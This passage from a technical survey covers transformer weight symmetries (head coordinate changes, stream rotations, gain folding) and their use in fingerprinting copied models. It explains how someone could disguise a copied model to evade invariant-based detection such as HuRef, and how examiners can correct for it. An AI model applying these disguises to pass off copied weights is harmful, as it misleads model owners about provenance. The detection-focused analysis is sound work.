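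In a head without RoPE, the matrix C has k² entries, and if W_Q has full column rank, each C gives a different W_Q C. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) therefore gives the continuous query-key freedom as k² dimensions per head. *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that grouping replaces the number of heads in the total with the number of groups, and that RoPE replaces k² with k. For 32 query heads of width 128, one layer has the following numbers of free parameters.

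| Attention layer | Query-key | Value-output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| 8 key groups | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| RoPE | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| RoPE and 8 key groups | 1,024 | 131,072 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the layout in the last row. For Llama-2-70B, which has 64 heads in 8 groups, Morrow gives 131,072 free query-key parameters per layer. This figure accounts for the grouping but not for the model's use of RoPE. With RoPE included, Morrow's formula gives 1,024 per layer. Faroz counts 7,168 free query-key parameters in the whole of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers with two key heads each.

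Even in the standard layer, the free parameters are only a small fraction of the query and key weights. Morrow shows that this fraction is 1/(2h) when the h heads together are as wide as the residual stream, which is 1/64 for 32 heads. A low count gives the examiner fewer numbers to solve for, but it does not limit how different the weights can look, as the quarter turn shows.

### QK-normalisation and biases

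Several recent models, including Qwen3, apply RMSNorm to each query and key vector before RoPE, with norm gains that all heads in a layer share. This QK-normalisation changes the query-key freedom in several ways that follow from the RMSNorm formula.

The norm removes a query's overall scale, so multiplying W_Q by any positive number has practically no effect, and W_K no longer has to compensate. Apart from this overall factor, the change of coordinates must preserve the length of every query, so a suspect can no longer stretch one pair relative to another in the weight matrices. The suspect can still do so in the gains, by multiplying both query gains of a pair by some factor and dividing both key gains by the same factor.

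The gains also restrict the rotations. Suppose the gains for a pair of query coordinates are 1 and 2, so they stretch the query along the second axis. If the suspect has first rotated the pair by 30 degrees, the stretch would have to act along a slanted direction, which a list of gains cannot express. Unless the two gains have the same magnitude, the suspect can rotate the pair only by multiples of a quarter turn. For a quarter turn, the suspect must also exchange the two gains and, because the heads share them, turn the pair in every head of the layer at once. If the gains in every pair differ in magnitude, a layer with 32 query heads and 8 key heads has 40 free scale factors in its weight matrices and 64 in its gains, instead of the 1,024 free numbers it has without the norm. The suspect can still apply the quarter turn and can still make a query matrix exactly orthogonal to its original.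 The values do not pass through the norm, so their freedom is unchanged.

Many models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, add bias vectors to the queries, keys and values. These biases are in the head's coordinates, so they must change with the weights: b_Q → b_Q C, b_K → b_K C⁻ᵀ and b_V → b_V N. The same rule holds with RoPE, because the model adds the biases before it rotates the queries and keys.

Without RoPE and QK-normalisation, the key bias has no effect on the model's output. It adds (x_m W_Q + b_Q) b_Kᵀ to the score of position m for position n. This term does not depend on n, so it shifts every score in the row by the same amount, which leaves the softmax unchanged. Morrow confirmed this by training a small GPT on Shakespeare, where the gradient of the key bias was numerically zero whichever optimiser was used. Anyone who copies GPT-2 can therefore write arbitrary numbers into its key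 biases, so comparisons should exclude them. With RoPE, the extra term is (x_m W_Q + b_Q) R_{m−n} b_Kᵀ, which does depend on n, so the key bias of Qwen2.5 affects its output.

The value biases are partly redundant. Each row of S sums to one, so a head's value bias adds the same vector b_V W_O to the output at every position. Only the sum of these vectors over all heads, plus any output bias in the layer, affects the result. In GPT-2, which has an output bias, a suspect can set all the value biases to zero and add their combined effect to the output bias.

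### When the list of symmetries is complete

Several theorems state when head reordering and the matrices C and N account for every symmetry of a single attention layer.

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, consider two standard attention layers with the same number of heads and the same head widths. They prove that if both layers give the same output for every input of every length, then one results from the other by reordering the heads and applying an invertible C and N to each. Their assumptions are:

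- No head is wider than the residual stream.
- Every QK product and every VO product has the largest rank its size allows, which is k for heads of width k.
- No two heads of the same layer have the same QK product.

The core of the proof is a statement about heads in general. Let A_1, …, A_h be different d × d matrices, and suppose that

Σ_i softmax(X A_i Xᵀ) X B_i = 0 for every input X.

Then every B_i is zero, which means that heads with different attention patterns cannot cancel each other out. If two layers compute the same function, their difference is zero for every input. If a QK product of one layer did not occur in the other, its corresponding VO product would have to be zero, which contradicts the rank assumption. So the QK products of the two layers match one to one, and the corresponding VO products are equal. Finally, any two factorizations of the same rank-k matrix into a d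 × k and a k × d matrix differ by an invertible k × k matrix.

The assumption that heads have different QK products is necessary because, as Theus and colleagues observed, a head can be split into two with the same QK product, one carrying a fraction α of the VO product and the other 1 − α. The two heads' summed output is the same for every α, but no choice of C and N turns the weights for one α into those for another. Randomly chosen weights satisfy all the assumptions with probability one. Pruning can break the assumptions by setting a head's output matrix to zero, because the head's queries and keys can then be anything without affecting the output.

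The formula in the theorem has no causal mask, which in a language model prevents a position from attending to later ones, but for standard attention the result also holds with a mask. The last position attends to all the others even with a mask, so if two masked layers agree on every input, the same layers without masks agree at the last position. Without position information, any token can be moved to the last place, so the unmasked layers agree at every position. The theorem also covers grouped-query attention, which is standard attention in which some heads have equal key and value matrices.

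Tran and colleagues proved the corresponding result for RoPE in 2026. If two RoPE attention layers compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and differ only by the order of the heads, an invertible N for each head, and a C made of scaled rotations. The result requires all the weight matrices to have rank k and the matrix W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ to be nonzero at every distance t. It also requires that no two heads have the same W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ at every distance. At distance zero, where a token attends to itself, the score depends only on the symmetric part of the QK product, so that part must be nonzero. The proof multiplies out the softmax denominators, which leaves a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, and uses the fact that such a sum vanishes everywhere only if its terms cancel in an obvious way.

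Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, arrive at the same two groups. They call them gauge groups, after the physics term for changes of description that leave everything observable the same. They assume that the projection matrices have full column rank and that the heads satisfy a further condition called attention controllability. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters, which is consistent with twelve layers of twelve heads of width 64. A companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, adds that for typical weights every group element except the identity changes the weights, so these counts are the true dimensions of the orbits.

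They also tested their result on GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, while the others they tried caused large errors. This confirms that the listed transformations work, but finding some that fail does not prove that the list is complete. GPT-2 does not use RoPE, so the experiment did not test the smaller group that applies to models with RoPE.

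The theorems on attention layers by both groups of Tran and colleagues require the two layers to agree on every real matrix X, but a layer inside a network never receives most of these matrices. The first layer of Llama-2-7B receives only 32,000 different rows, one for each vocabulary entry. Restricting the inputs can create new symmetries. For example, the entries of a LayerNorm's output vector always sum to zero if it has no learned gain or bias, so adding the same number to every entry of a column of W_Q does not change the queries. This change is a symmetry of the network but not of the attention layer alone.

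The changes that Tran and colleagues list for a whole block preserve its function, but other changes may do so too. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Wang and Wang, by contrast, state that the symmetry group of a full model is the product of the groups of its layers. This product does not include every change that preserves a transformer's function. It contains only changes that can be made to each layer independently, so it leaves out permutations of the residual stream's coordinates.

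## Rotating the residual stream

All the changes described so far cancel inside a single layer, so a suspect can choose different ones for each layer. A suspect can also change the coordinates of the residual stream, but must make the same change throughout the model because every layer reads from the stream and adds to it.

### One change for every layer

Let T be an invertible d × d matrix, and suppose we replace the residual stream H with HT everywhere. The embedding matrix E then becomes ET. A layer that added Z to the stream must now add ZT, because HT + ZT = (H + Z)T. Each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes T⁻¹W, which cancels the T.

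| Part of the model | Change |
|---|---|
| Embedding matrix E, and position vectors if the model adds any | multiply by T from the right |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_G, W₁ and the router of a mixture-of-experts layer | multiply by T⁻¹ from the left |
| W_O, W₂ and the biases of a layer's output | multiply by T from the right |
| Biases inside a layer, such as b_Q and b₁ | none |
| Output matrix U | multiply by T⁻¹ from the left |

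*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves these rules for matrices that preserve length. Its method compresses a model by rotating the stream and then deleting some of its coordinates. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, likewise concludes that the embeddings, all layers and the output matrix must share one rotation.

These rules leave the queries, keys, values and neuron inputs unchanged, so RoPE, the softmax and the activation functions do not restrict T. A suspect can therefore combine T with all the earlier changes to heads and neurons.

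Using a different matrix in each layer requires changing the architecture as well as the weights. Ashkboos and colleagues did this because the best coordinates for compression differ from layer to layer, and they had to insert an extra matrix multiplication into each residual connection to convert between coordinates. A suspect who keeps the original architecture can choose only one T for the whole model.

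The normalisation layers are the only remaining obstacle, because they act directly on the stream's coordinates. Let n(h) = h / rms(h) denote normalisation without gains, so RMSNorm(h) = n(h) diag(g).

### Permutations, sign flips and scaling

If T is a permutation matrix P, the root mean square stays the same and the gains move with their coordinates, from g to gP. The 4,096 coordinates of Llama-2-7B can be ordered in 4,096! ways, a number with 13,020 digits. The neurons have far more possible orders, since they can be reordered separately in each layer, but reordering the stream changes every weight matrix. A permutation of the stream lowered the PCS of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.04.

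T can also be a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1, which flips the signs of some coordinates. Squaring removes the signs, so the root mean square does not change and the gains can stay the same. The suspect negates the corresponding columns of E, W_O and W₂ and the corresponding rows of the matrices that read the stream. No entry changes position, but flipping half the coordinates makes about half of each matrix's contribution to the inner product negative, which brings PCS close to zero unless a few coordinates dominate.

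Sweeney applied random signed permutations to five RMSNorm models and compared their logits before and after in 32-bit arithmetic. The largest difference was 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, for Llama-2-7B-chat. Two deliberately incorrect transformations, which are not symmetries, caused much larger changes. Flipping signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a logit by 105.8. Adding output biases to TinyLlama and then transforming the rest of the model but not the biases changed a logit by 10.1.

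To scale the stream by a positive number c, the suspect multiplies only E, W_O, W₂ and any output biases by c. The norm removes this factor, since n(ch) = n(h), so the matrices that read the stream can stay as they are. The tiny constant that prevents division by zero in the norm must become c² times as large. This constant is part of the model's published configuration, so an unusual value could be a clue.

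Scaling alone disguises a model only weakly. E, W_O and W₂ hold about 31 percent of the parameters of Llama-2-7B. If all weights are of similar size, even a very large c lowers PCS only to √0.31, or about 0.56.

### Rescaling and folding the gains

The gains act just before the matrices that read the stream. A layer receives n(h) diag(g) W, which depends on the gains and on W only through their product. For any invertible diagonal matrix D, a suspect can therefore replace

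diag(g) → diag(g) D, W → D⁻¹W.

All matrices that take their input from the same norm must change together. These are W_Q, W_K and W_V after the norm before attention, W_G and W₁ after the norm before the feed-forward layer, and U after the final norm. The change does not affect the residual stream, so each norm can have its own D. Llama-2-7B has 65 norms, which gives 65 × 4,096 = 266,240 free factors.

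Gain folding means choosing D so that every gain becomes 1, which turns W into diag(g)W. Engineers fold gains for practical reasons. On the 8-bit integer chip described in *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026), for example, folding makes every entry in the table of gains 127, and rounding the gains causes no error.

### Two results about rotation

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QQᵀ = I. It rotates the stream, possibly with a reflection, and preserves the length of every vector. Published results seem to disagree about whether a suspect can use any orthogonal matrix as T.

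Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, a later detection method by the first author of *HuRef*, prove that scaled signed permutations can pass through RMSNorm if the gains change accordingly. They go on to argue that rotations generally cannot. Their argument requires the output of the norm to undergo the same change as its input:

RMSNorm′(hQ) = RMSNorm(h) Q for every h.

RMSNorm′ is the norm with new gains g′. Because Q preserves length, the root mean square is the same on both sides and cancels. This leaves Q diag(g′) = diag(g) Q, or

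diag(g′) = Qᵀ diag(g) Q.

A norm stores one gain per coordinate, so the matrix on the right must be diagonal. This holds when Q is a signed permutation, which only reorders the gains, but not for most other rotations.

Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the gains, so that the norm computes only n(h) and the next matrix is diag(g)W. Because Q preserves length, n(hQ) = n(h)Q. They then replace the next matrix with Qᵀ diag(g) W, and the layer receives

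n(hQ) Qᵀ diag(g) W = n(h) QQᵀ diag(g) W = n(h) diag(g) W,

exactly as in the original model. The layer's output matrix adds the result to the stream in rotated coordinates, and the same argument applies to every later layer and finally to U. It works for every orthogonal Q.

Both arguments are correct. They use the same norm and the fact that rotations preserve length, but they differ in how the matrix after the norm, W, may change. Zeng, Chen and colleagues allow W to become only QᵀW, so the new gains alone would have to make up for the rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues also allow the gains to be multiplied into W. *QuaRot* (2024) states the condition explicitly. The rotation commutes with the norm as long as the norm applies no gains, so the method first moves any gains into adjacent matrices.

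The larger set of changes is the one that matters to an examiner, because a suspect can fold the gains. Zeng, Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that, apart from the effects of further training, a suspect who wants to preserve the model's behaviour can change the embeddings only by a scaled signed permutation, so their detection algorithm searches only for signed permutations.

Folding need not leave a visible trace either. A model whose gains are all exactly 1 would look odd, but the suspect can choose any nonzero gains g′ and store

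diag(g′)⁻¹ Qᵀ diag(g) W

as the next matrix. The new gains could be the original ones or could come from an unrelated model.

### A rotation by 45 degrees

Take a stream of width 2 with gains (2, 1), and let Q have the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, which is a rotation by 45 degrees. Multiplying out gives

Qᵀ diag(2, 1) Q: rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5).

Because of the entries of 0.5, each output coordinate of the norm would have to depend on both input coordinates, but a list of gains can only scale each coordinate separately.

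For a concrete input, let h = (1, 7), whose root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5. Let W be a single column with the entries 3 and 1. The original layer normalises h to (0.2, 1.4), applies the gains to get (0.4, 1.4), and receives

0.4 · 3 + 1.4 · 1 = 2.6.

The rotated stream holds hQ = (−6, 8)/√2. Its root mean square is also 5, so it normalises to (−1.2, 1.6)/√2. Suppose the suspect leaves the gains at (2, 1) and changes W only to QᵀW = (2, 4)/√2. The layer then receives

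(−2.4 · 2 + 1.6 · 4)/2 = 0.8,

which is wrong. Other gains could repair the result for this particular h, but no pair of gains works for every h.

With folding, the column first becomes diag(2, 1)W = (6, 1), and rotating it gives (5, 7)/√2. The gains are now both 1, and the layer receives

(−1.2 · 5 + 1.6 · 7)/2 = 2.6,

as before. To put the original gains back, the suspect halves the column's first entry, giving (2.5, 7)/√2. The result is (−2.4 · 2.5 + 1.6 · 7)/2 = 2.6 again. The published norm then has its original gains of 2 and 1, although the stream has turned by 45 degrees.

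### The limits of both results

Some models allow more than signed permutations even with the gains in place. If two coordinates have equal gains, rotating them into each other leaves diag(g) unchanged. In the most extreme case, all coordinates share a single gain. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that such a norm is compatible with every orthogonal matrix, even when it includes the constant that prevents division by zero.

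In a real model, the two coordinates would need matching gains in every norm, because all norms share the stream. Sweeney proved that if no two coordinates match in every norm, signed permutations are the only orthogonal changes that leave the gains in place. He then checked the stored gains of five models from the Llama-3.2, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Some individual norms had ties, involving up to 345 coordinates, but no model had a pair of coordinates that matched in all its norms.

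Folding does not help with a matrix T that stretches some directions more than others. Let B be the product of the gains and all the matrices that read from one norm, placed side by side. With T applied, the layer receives n(hT)B′ instead of n(h)B, for some new matrix B′. These can be equal for every h only if hTB′ always points in the same direction as hB. If B has rank d, this forces TB′ = λB for a single number λ, and then rms(hT) = λ · rms(h) for every h. T therefore multiplies all lengths by the same factor, so it is an orthogonal matrix times a number. For a stream of width 4,096, the orthogonal matrices have 4,096 · 4,095 / 2, or about 8.4 million, free parameters.

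However, Theus and colleagues point out that Q may be rectangular, so the new stream can be wider than the old one. If Q has size d × D, with D > d and QQᵀ = I, then hQ has the same length as h but more coordinates. Its root mean square is therefore smaller, and n(hQ) = √(D/d) · n(h)Q. Dividing the matrices that read the stream by √(D/d) corrects this. A suspect could give Llama-2-7B a stream of width 5,120 in this way, with a correction factor of 1.118. PCS would then be undefined, because the two models' matrices have different shapes.

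Folding also depends on where the norms are. Some models, including Gemma 3, normalise a layer's output as well, just before adding it to the stream, and this blocks most rotations. The layer then adds n(y) diag(g) to the stream, where y is the output of W_O or W₂. No matrix comes between the gains and the addition, so the suspect cannot fold the gains forwards. Folding them backwards into W_O fails because the norm would then divide by the root mean square of y diag(g) instead of y.

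The suspect can still rotate y by some orthogonal matrix A and choose new gains g′, but this requires

A diag(g′) = diag(g) Q.

Left-multiplying each side by its transpose gives diag(g′)² = Qᵀ diag(g)² Q. This is the condition of Zeng, Chen and colleagues with squared gains. In models of this kind, scaled signed permutations are the only remaining symmetries of the residual stream, unless two coordinates have gains of equal magnitude in all of these norms.

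### What LayerNorm changes

Let M be the d × d matrix that performs LayerNorm's mean subtraction, so that hM is h with its mean removed from every coordinate. Then

LayerNorm(h) = n(hM) diag(g) + β,

where β is the learned bias. A rotation now has to preserve the mean subtraction as well as the length. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the mean singles out one direction, that of the vector whose entries are all 1.

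Permutations preserve this direction, but individual sign flips do not. For example, h = (3, 1) has mean 2 and becomes (1, −1) after the subtraction. Flipping the second sign of h gives (3, −1), which has mean 1 and becomes (2, −2), whereas the flipped model would need (1, 1). This mismatch is why Sweeney's sign flips ruined GPT-2. He finds that, with the gains in place, LayerNorm generally allows only permutations and a flip of all signs at once, which also reverses the sign of β.

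*Transformer models are gauge invariant* derives a larger set, consisting of all rotations that leave the all-ones vector fixed. The derivation omits the learned gains, so for a real model this result also depends on folding them. The bias β can be folded by adding βW to the bias of the next matrix W.

Ashkboos and colleagues remove the restriction to these rotations by converting LayerNorm into RMSNorm. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so the matrices that write to the stream can do it in advance. They replace

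E → EM, W_O → W_O M, W₂ → W₂M,

and treat the output biases in the same way. Every term in the stream then has mean zero, and so does their sum. LayerNorm's own subtraction has nothing left to remove, and an RMSNorm can take its place. The outputs do not change, because every layer and the output matrix see the stream only through a norm that would have removed the mean anyway. After gain folding, any orthogonal Q can pass.

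The converted model needs code that uses RMSNorm, but a suspect who wants to keep LayerNorm can still rotate the residual stream almost as freely. For GPT-2's width of 768, the rotations that fix the all-ones vector have 293,761 free parameters, compared with 294,528 for all rotations. The other 767 parameters only determine where a rotation sends the all-ones vector, whose direction LayerNorm discards.

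With LayerNorm, but not RMSNorm, the suspect can also add a constant to every entry of a row of E, W_O or W₂, using a different constant for each row. This changes only the mean of the stream, which LayerNorm subtracts before each layer. An examiner can undo this by subtracting each row's mean from its entries, which is the same as multiplying the matrices by M.

### Tied embeddings

Models with tied embeddings set U = Eᵀ. Gemma 3, for example, uses one table with 262,144 rows for both embedding and unembedding (*A Method for Layer Bit-Width Allocation in LLM Quantization via Performance Maximization*, 2026).

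An orthogonal change of basis Q keeps the embedding and unembedding tied, because E becomes EQ and U becomes QᵀEᵀ, the transpose of EQ. Sweeney's signed permutations are orthogonal, so they work on tied models without special treatment. Scaling by c also works if the suspect divides the final gains by c, since the logits would otherwise grow by that factor.

Folding the final norm's gains into the output matrix changes it to diag(g)Eᵀ but leaves the embedding matrix as E, so the two are no longer tied. After a full rotation, the suspect model has to store EQ and Qᵀ diag(g) Eᵀ separately. For Llama-3.2-1B, whose embedding matrix has 128,256 rows and 2,048 columns, this adds about 263 million parameters to a model of 1.24 billion. The suspect model can avoid this only by leaving the final gains in place, in which case the condition of Zeng, Chen and colleagues applies to that norm.

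A separated pair of matrices would still give the examiner a clue. Multiplying the two gives

EQ · Qᵀ diag(g) Eᵀ = E diag(g) Eᵀ,

which is symmetric. Two matrices that a developer trained separately have no reason to give a symmetric product. The full product has one row and one column per vocabulary entry, but a few thousand tokens are enough for the test. If the final gains are not all 1, the examiner must put them between the two matrices before multiplying.

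### Rotations in quantised models

Quantisation methods routinely rotate the residual stream to spread out a few very large activations, as they do with the rotations inside attention heads. A common choice for Q is a Hadamard matrix with random sign flips, in which every entry is 1/√d or −1/√d. In a stream of width 4,096, this matrix turns a single coordinate of size 64 into 4,096 coordinates of size 1.

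Ashkboos and colleagues introduced this procedure. *ConQuR* (2026) describes how methods of this kind first fold the gains into the adjacent matrices and then absorb the rotation into the weights. *LIRQuant* (2026) keeps the entire stream in rotated coordinates. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns the rotation instead of drawing it at random. It can use any rotation because the model computes the same function under all of them before quantisation. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the method to a vision transformer. It removes the mean subtraction and folds the gains before rotating, and it rotates the position vectors along with the embeddings.

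These methods would not work if the rotation damaged the model. The compression results of Ashkboos and colleagues give a rough check, because the error they measured includes any error from the rotation. They rotated OPT-66B, a LayerNorm model, and removed 10 percent of the model by deleting coordinates of the residual stream. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.33 to 9.43. For Llama-2-70B, the same procedure raised it from 3.32 to 3.69. When they instead deleted the columns with the smallest norms, perplexity rose into the thousands after a few columns. Their rotations differ from layer to layer, so these results test the algebra of rotation and folding, but not the use of one shared Q.

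Sweeney's figure of 1.28 × 10⁻⁴ measures output error more directly, but it is for signed permutations, which only move numbers and change their signs. A full rotation recomputes every weight, and the results must be rounded to the file's number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4 percent. The rotations that Bento and Seabra applied inside the layers also mix coordinates, and in bfloat16 they left the perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B unchanged at 9.56 and that of Llama-2-7B unchanged as well.

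A suspect can therefore rotate a model with published tools and no training. Ashkboos and colleagues have released their code, and the rotation requires only a matrix multiplication for each weight matrix. Quantisation tools also produce rotated weights, so a rotated stream does not prove bad intent.

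## Products of weight matrices that cancel the transformations

Someone can disguise a copied model by multiplying its weight matrices by other matrices that cancel when the model runs. An examiner can make these other matrices cancel without running the model by multiplying together the weight matrices that the model uses consecutively. HuRef's three invariant terms are products of this kind.

### How the terms cancel a disguise

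Take one head of a copy in which the suspect has changed the head's coordinates with an invertible matrix C and rotated the residual stream with an orthogonal matrix Q. Leaving the norm gains aside for now, its query and key matrices are

W_Q′ = QᵀW_Q C and W_K′ = QᵀW_K C⁻ᵀ.

The QK product of the copy no longer contains C:

W_Q′ W_K′ᵀ = QᵀW_Q C C⁻¹ W_KᵀQ = Qᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Q.

The rotation remains on both sides. To remove it, the examiner needs something else that turned with the stream, and the embedding matrix did, because E became EQ. Let X̂ be the K × d matrix that holds the embeddings of K chosen tokens. In the copy it is X̂Q, and multiplying by it on both sides gives

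X̂Q · QᵀW_Q W_KᵀQ · QᵀX̂ᵀ = X̂ W_Q W_Kᵀ X̂ᵀ.

Zeng and colleagues define three such terms for each layer:

M_a = X̂ W_Q W_Kᵀ X̂ᵀ,

M_b = X̂ W_V W_O X̂ᵀ,

M_f = X̂ W₁ W₂ X̂ᵀ.

Each term is a K × K matrix. An entry of M_a looks like the attention score of one token for another, but the model never computes it, because many earlier layers have added to the residual stream before it reaches a late layer. The embeddings serve only as reference vectors in the same coordinates as the weights.

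Suppose the stream has width 2, two tokens have the embeddings x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), and the QK product has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The entry of M_a for x and y is then (1, 4) · (3, 1) = 7. If we rotate the stream with the matrix whose rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the embeddings become (−1, 2) and (1, 3), and the rows of the QK product become (0.04, 0.72) and (−1.28, 1.96). Every entry of the QK product has changed, but the entry of M_a is still (−2.6, 3.2) · (1, 3) = 7.

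Zeng and colleagues wrote the derivation for a permutation P of the stream's coordinates and did not list rotations. The derivation uses only one property of P, PPᵀ = I, which every orthogonal matrix has. Their terms therefore also cancel sign flips and rotations.

| Multiplication | What it cancels |
|---|---|
| W_Q by W_Kᵀ | change of query and key coordinates in a head (C) |
| W_V by W_O | change of value coordinates in a head (N) |
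| W₁ by W₂ | order of the neurons, and factors moved between the up- and down-projections |
| Embeddings on both sides | permutation, sign flips and rotation of the stream |

Zeng and colleagues' slides give the attention derivation for a single head. With several heads, an examiner can multiply the full matrices stored in the model file. The result is the sum of the heads' products, so it doesn't depend on the order of the heads either. In grouped-query attention, the full query and key matrices have different widths, so the examiner must first repeat each shared key head once for every query head that uses it. *SELF* does this for Qwen2.5-7B.

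Multiplying the stream by a positive number c multiplies M_a by c² and the other two terms by c³. This does not affect the cosine between two models' versions of one term, but it changes how much each term counts if the examiner joins all the terms into one vector. Normalising each term separately prevents this. Widening the stream with a rectangular Q also only multiplies each term by a constant, and the terms remain K × K, so an examiner can still compare models of different widths, for which PCS is undefined.

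### Which tokens and which layers

Using every token would take a lot of computation and make the terms' sizes differ between models. For a vocabulary of 32,000, each term would have about a billion entries. Zeng and colleagues use 4,096 tokens, which gives 16.8 million entries per term. To choose them, they tokenise a large standard corpus with the model's own vocabulary, drop every token that never occurs, and keep the least frequent of the rest.

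Makers of derived models often add tokens to the base vocabulary, for example to cover another language. Dropping tokens that do not occur in the corpus is meant to remove these additions, so that the base model and its derivative have the same list. Zeng and colleagues prefer rare tokens because further training should change their embeddings least. An input embedding receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the training text. This argument is weaker for models with tied embeddings, where the output softmax gives every row of the shared matrix a gradient at every position.

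Zeng and colleagues take the terms from the last two layers, which gives six matrices for a model of any depth. They needed a fixed size because they feed the terms to a neural network, and they found two layers sufficient to tell models apart. An examiner who holds both sets of weights does not need a fixed size and can compute the terms for every layer, which also prevents a suspect from escaping detection by retraining only the last two. The last layers may not be the best choice. *SELF*, which uses a different fingerprint, separated related from unrelated models better with the first eight layers than with the last eight.

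### Symmetries that the list leaves out

Zeng and colleagues list three kinds of rewriting: invertible changes of coordinates inside attention, reordering of neurons, and reordering of the residual stream's coordinates. They state that the combination "includes all possible attacks" that keep the architecture and do not affect the output. This is incorrect, because the previous sections derived symmetries that are not on the list. Some of these are harmless because the terms cancel them, but others change the terms.

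| Symmetry missing from the list | Do the published terms stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Sign flips of stream coordinates | yes |
| Rotation of the stream, if all gains are 1 | yes |
| Factors moved between up- and down-projections | yes |
| Factors moved between norm gains and the next matrices | no |
| Constants added to rows of E, W_O or W₂ in LayerNorm models | no |
| Rescaled neurons in ReGLU or squared-ReLU layers | no |
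| Rescaled queries of single heads with QK-normalisation | no |

The norm gains matter most, since nearly every current model has them. The published formulas contain no gains because they are derived from equations that omit the norms. The cryptographic proof that Zeng and colleagues attach to a fingerprint also leaves out the gains. It certifies a computation from the chosen embeddings and the six matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O, W₁ and W₂ of each layer. Gains are also absent from the instructions for Zeng and colleagues' code, so anyone using the code would need to check how it treats them.

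Suppose both gains in the small example are 1, and a suspect changes the second to −1 and flips the signs of the second row of every matrix that reads from this norm. The layer still computes the same function, but the QK product now has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1), and the entry of M_a falls from 7 to 3. In a wide model, flipping half the gains reverses the sign of about half the contributions to each term's inner product with its original, so the cosine should drop to nearly zero. Negative gains would look odd, but a suspect could instead use positive factors of varying size, which lower the cosine less and are harder to notice.

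The remedy is to fold the gains into the matrices before multiplying. With g for the gains before attention and g₂ for those before the feed-forward layer, the corrected terms are

M_a = X̂ diag(g) W_Q W_Kᵀ diag(g) X̂ᵀ,

M_b = X̂ diag(g) W_V W_O X̂ᵀ,

M_f = X̂ diag(g₂) W₁ W₂ X̂ᵀ.

Multiplying the weights by the gains cancels any factor that the suspect moves from the gains into the weights. It also makes the terms invariant under full rotation in models whose gains differ from each other. After such a rotation, the copy stores diag(g′)⁻¹Qᵀ diag(g) W_Q. Multiplying this by the new gains g′ leaves Qᵀ diag(g) W_Q, and the Qᵀ cancels against the rotated embeddings. For LayerNorm models, the examiner also subtracts the mean from each row of X̂, W_O and W₂.

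Gated layers need a decision that the formula for M_f does not settle, because it was written for a layer with a single input matrix. In a SwiGLU layer, W₁ must be the up-projection, because the gate-times-down product is not invariant. With the up-projection in M_f, the gate appears in none of the three terms, although it holds about a fifth of Llama-2-7B's parameters. A fourth term can cover it:

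M_g = X̂ diag(g₂) W_G W_Gᵀ diag(g₂) X̂ᵀ.

The changes to neurons that SwiGLU allows leave W_G W_Gᵀ as it was, and the embeddings cancel any rotation.

With QK-normalisation, a suspect can multiply each head's query matrix by a different positive number. This changes the sum over heads, so the examiner has to normalise each head's term before combining the terms. The gains that act on the queries and keys go between W_Q and W_Kᵀ in the product.

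### A finer invariant for RoPE

In models with RoPE, the list includes too many transformations. It allows any invertible C, but RoPE permits only a scaled rotation of each coordinate pair. An invariant that cancels the extra transformations discards information that could distinguish two models.

The score of position m for position n depends on W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ, where t = m − n and R_t performs the positional rotations for distance t. This suggests using the whole family of products

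B_t = W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ for t = 0, 1, 2, …

as the invariant. An allowed C commutes with every R_t, so W_Q C R_t C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q R_t W_Kᵀ. The ordinary QK product is B₀, the member of the family for distance zero.

The family has a compact description. For coordinate pair j, let a and b be its two columns of W_Q, and c and e its two columns of W_K. Rotating the pair by an angle α and multiplying out gives

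cos α · (acᵀ + beᵀ) + sin α · (aeᵀ − bcᵀ).

Call the matrices in brackets S_j and A_j. Adding up the pairs, with α = tφ_j for the pair that turns by φ_j per position, gives

B_t = Σ_j [cos(tφ_j) S_j + sin(tφ_j) A_j].

A head of width 128 has 64 pairs, so 128 matrices determine its products at every distance. The ordinary QK product is only the sum of the S_j, so it omits the A_j and does not show which part of the sum belongs to which rotation speed.

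In the earlier example of a single pair, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) give S = 1 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 5 and A = 1 · 1 − 2 · 3 = −5. Doubling the first query coordinate and halving the first key coordinate leaves S at 5 but changes A to 2 · 1 − 2 · 1.5 = −1, so A reveals a change that RoPE does not allow. The scaled rotation that RoPE does allow turned the query into (−1, 3) and the key into (1, 2), for which S is still 5 and A is still −5.

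The matrices S_j and A_j are also a complete invariant for the changes that RoPE permits inside a head, as long as no pair's query or key columns are all zero. Writing the columns as complex vectors q = a + ib and r = c + ie makes S_j − iA_j the product of q and the conjugate of r. Another head with the same product can differ only by a complex factor z in q and the factor 1/z̄ in r. Multiplying by a complex number is a scaled rotation, which is exactly what RoPE allows.

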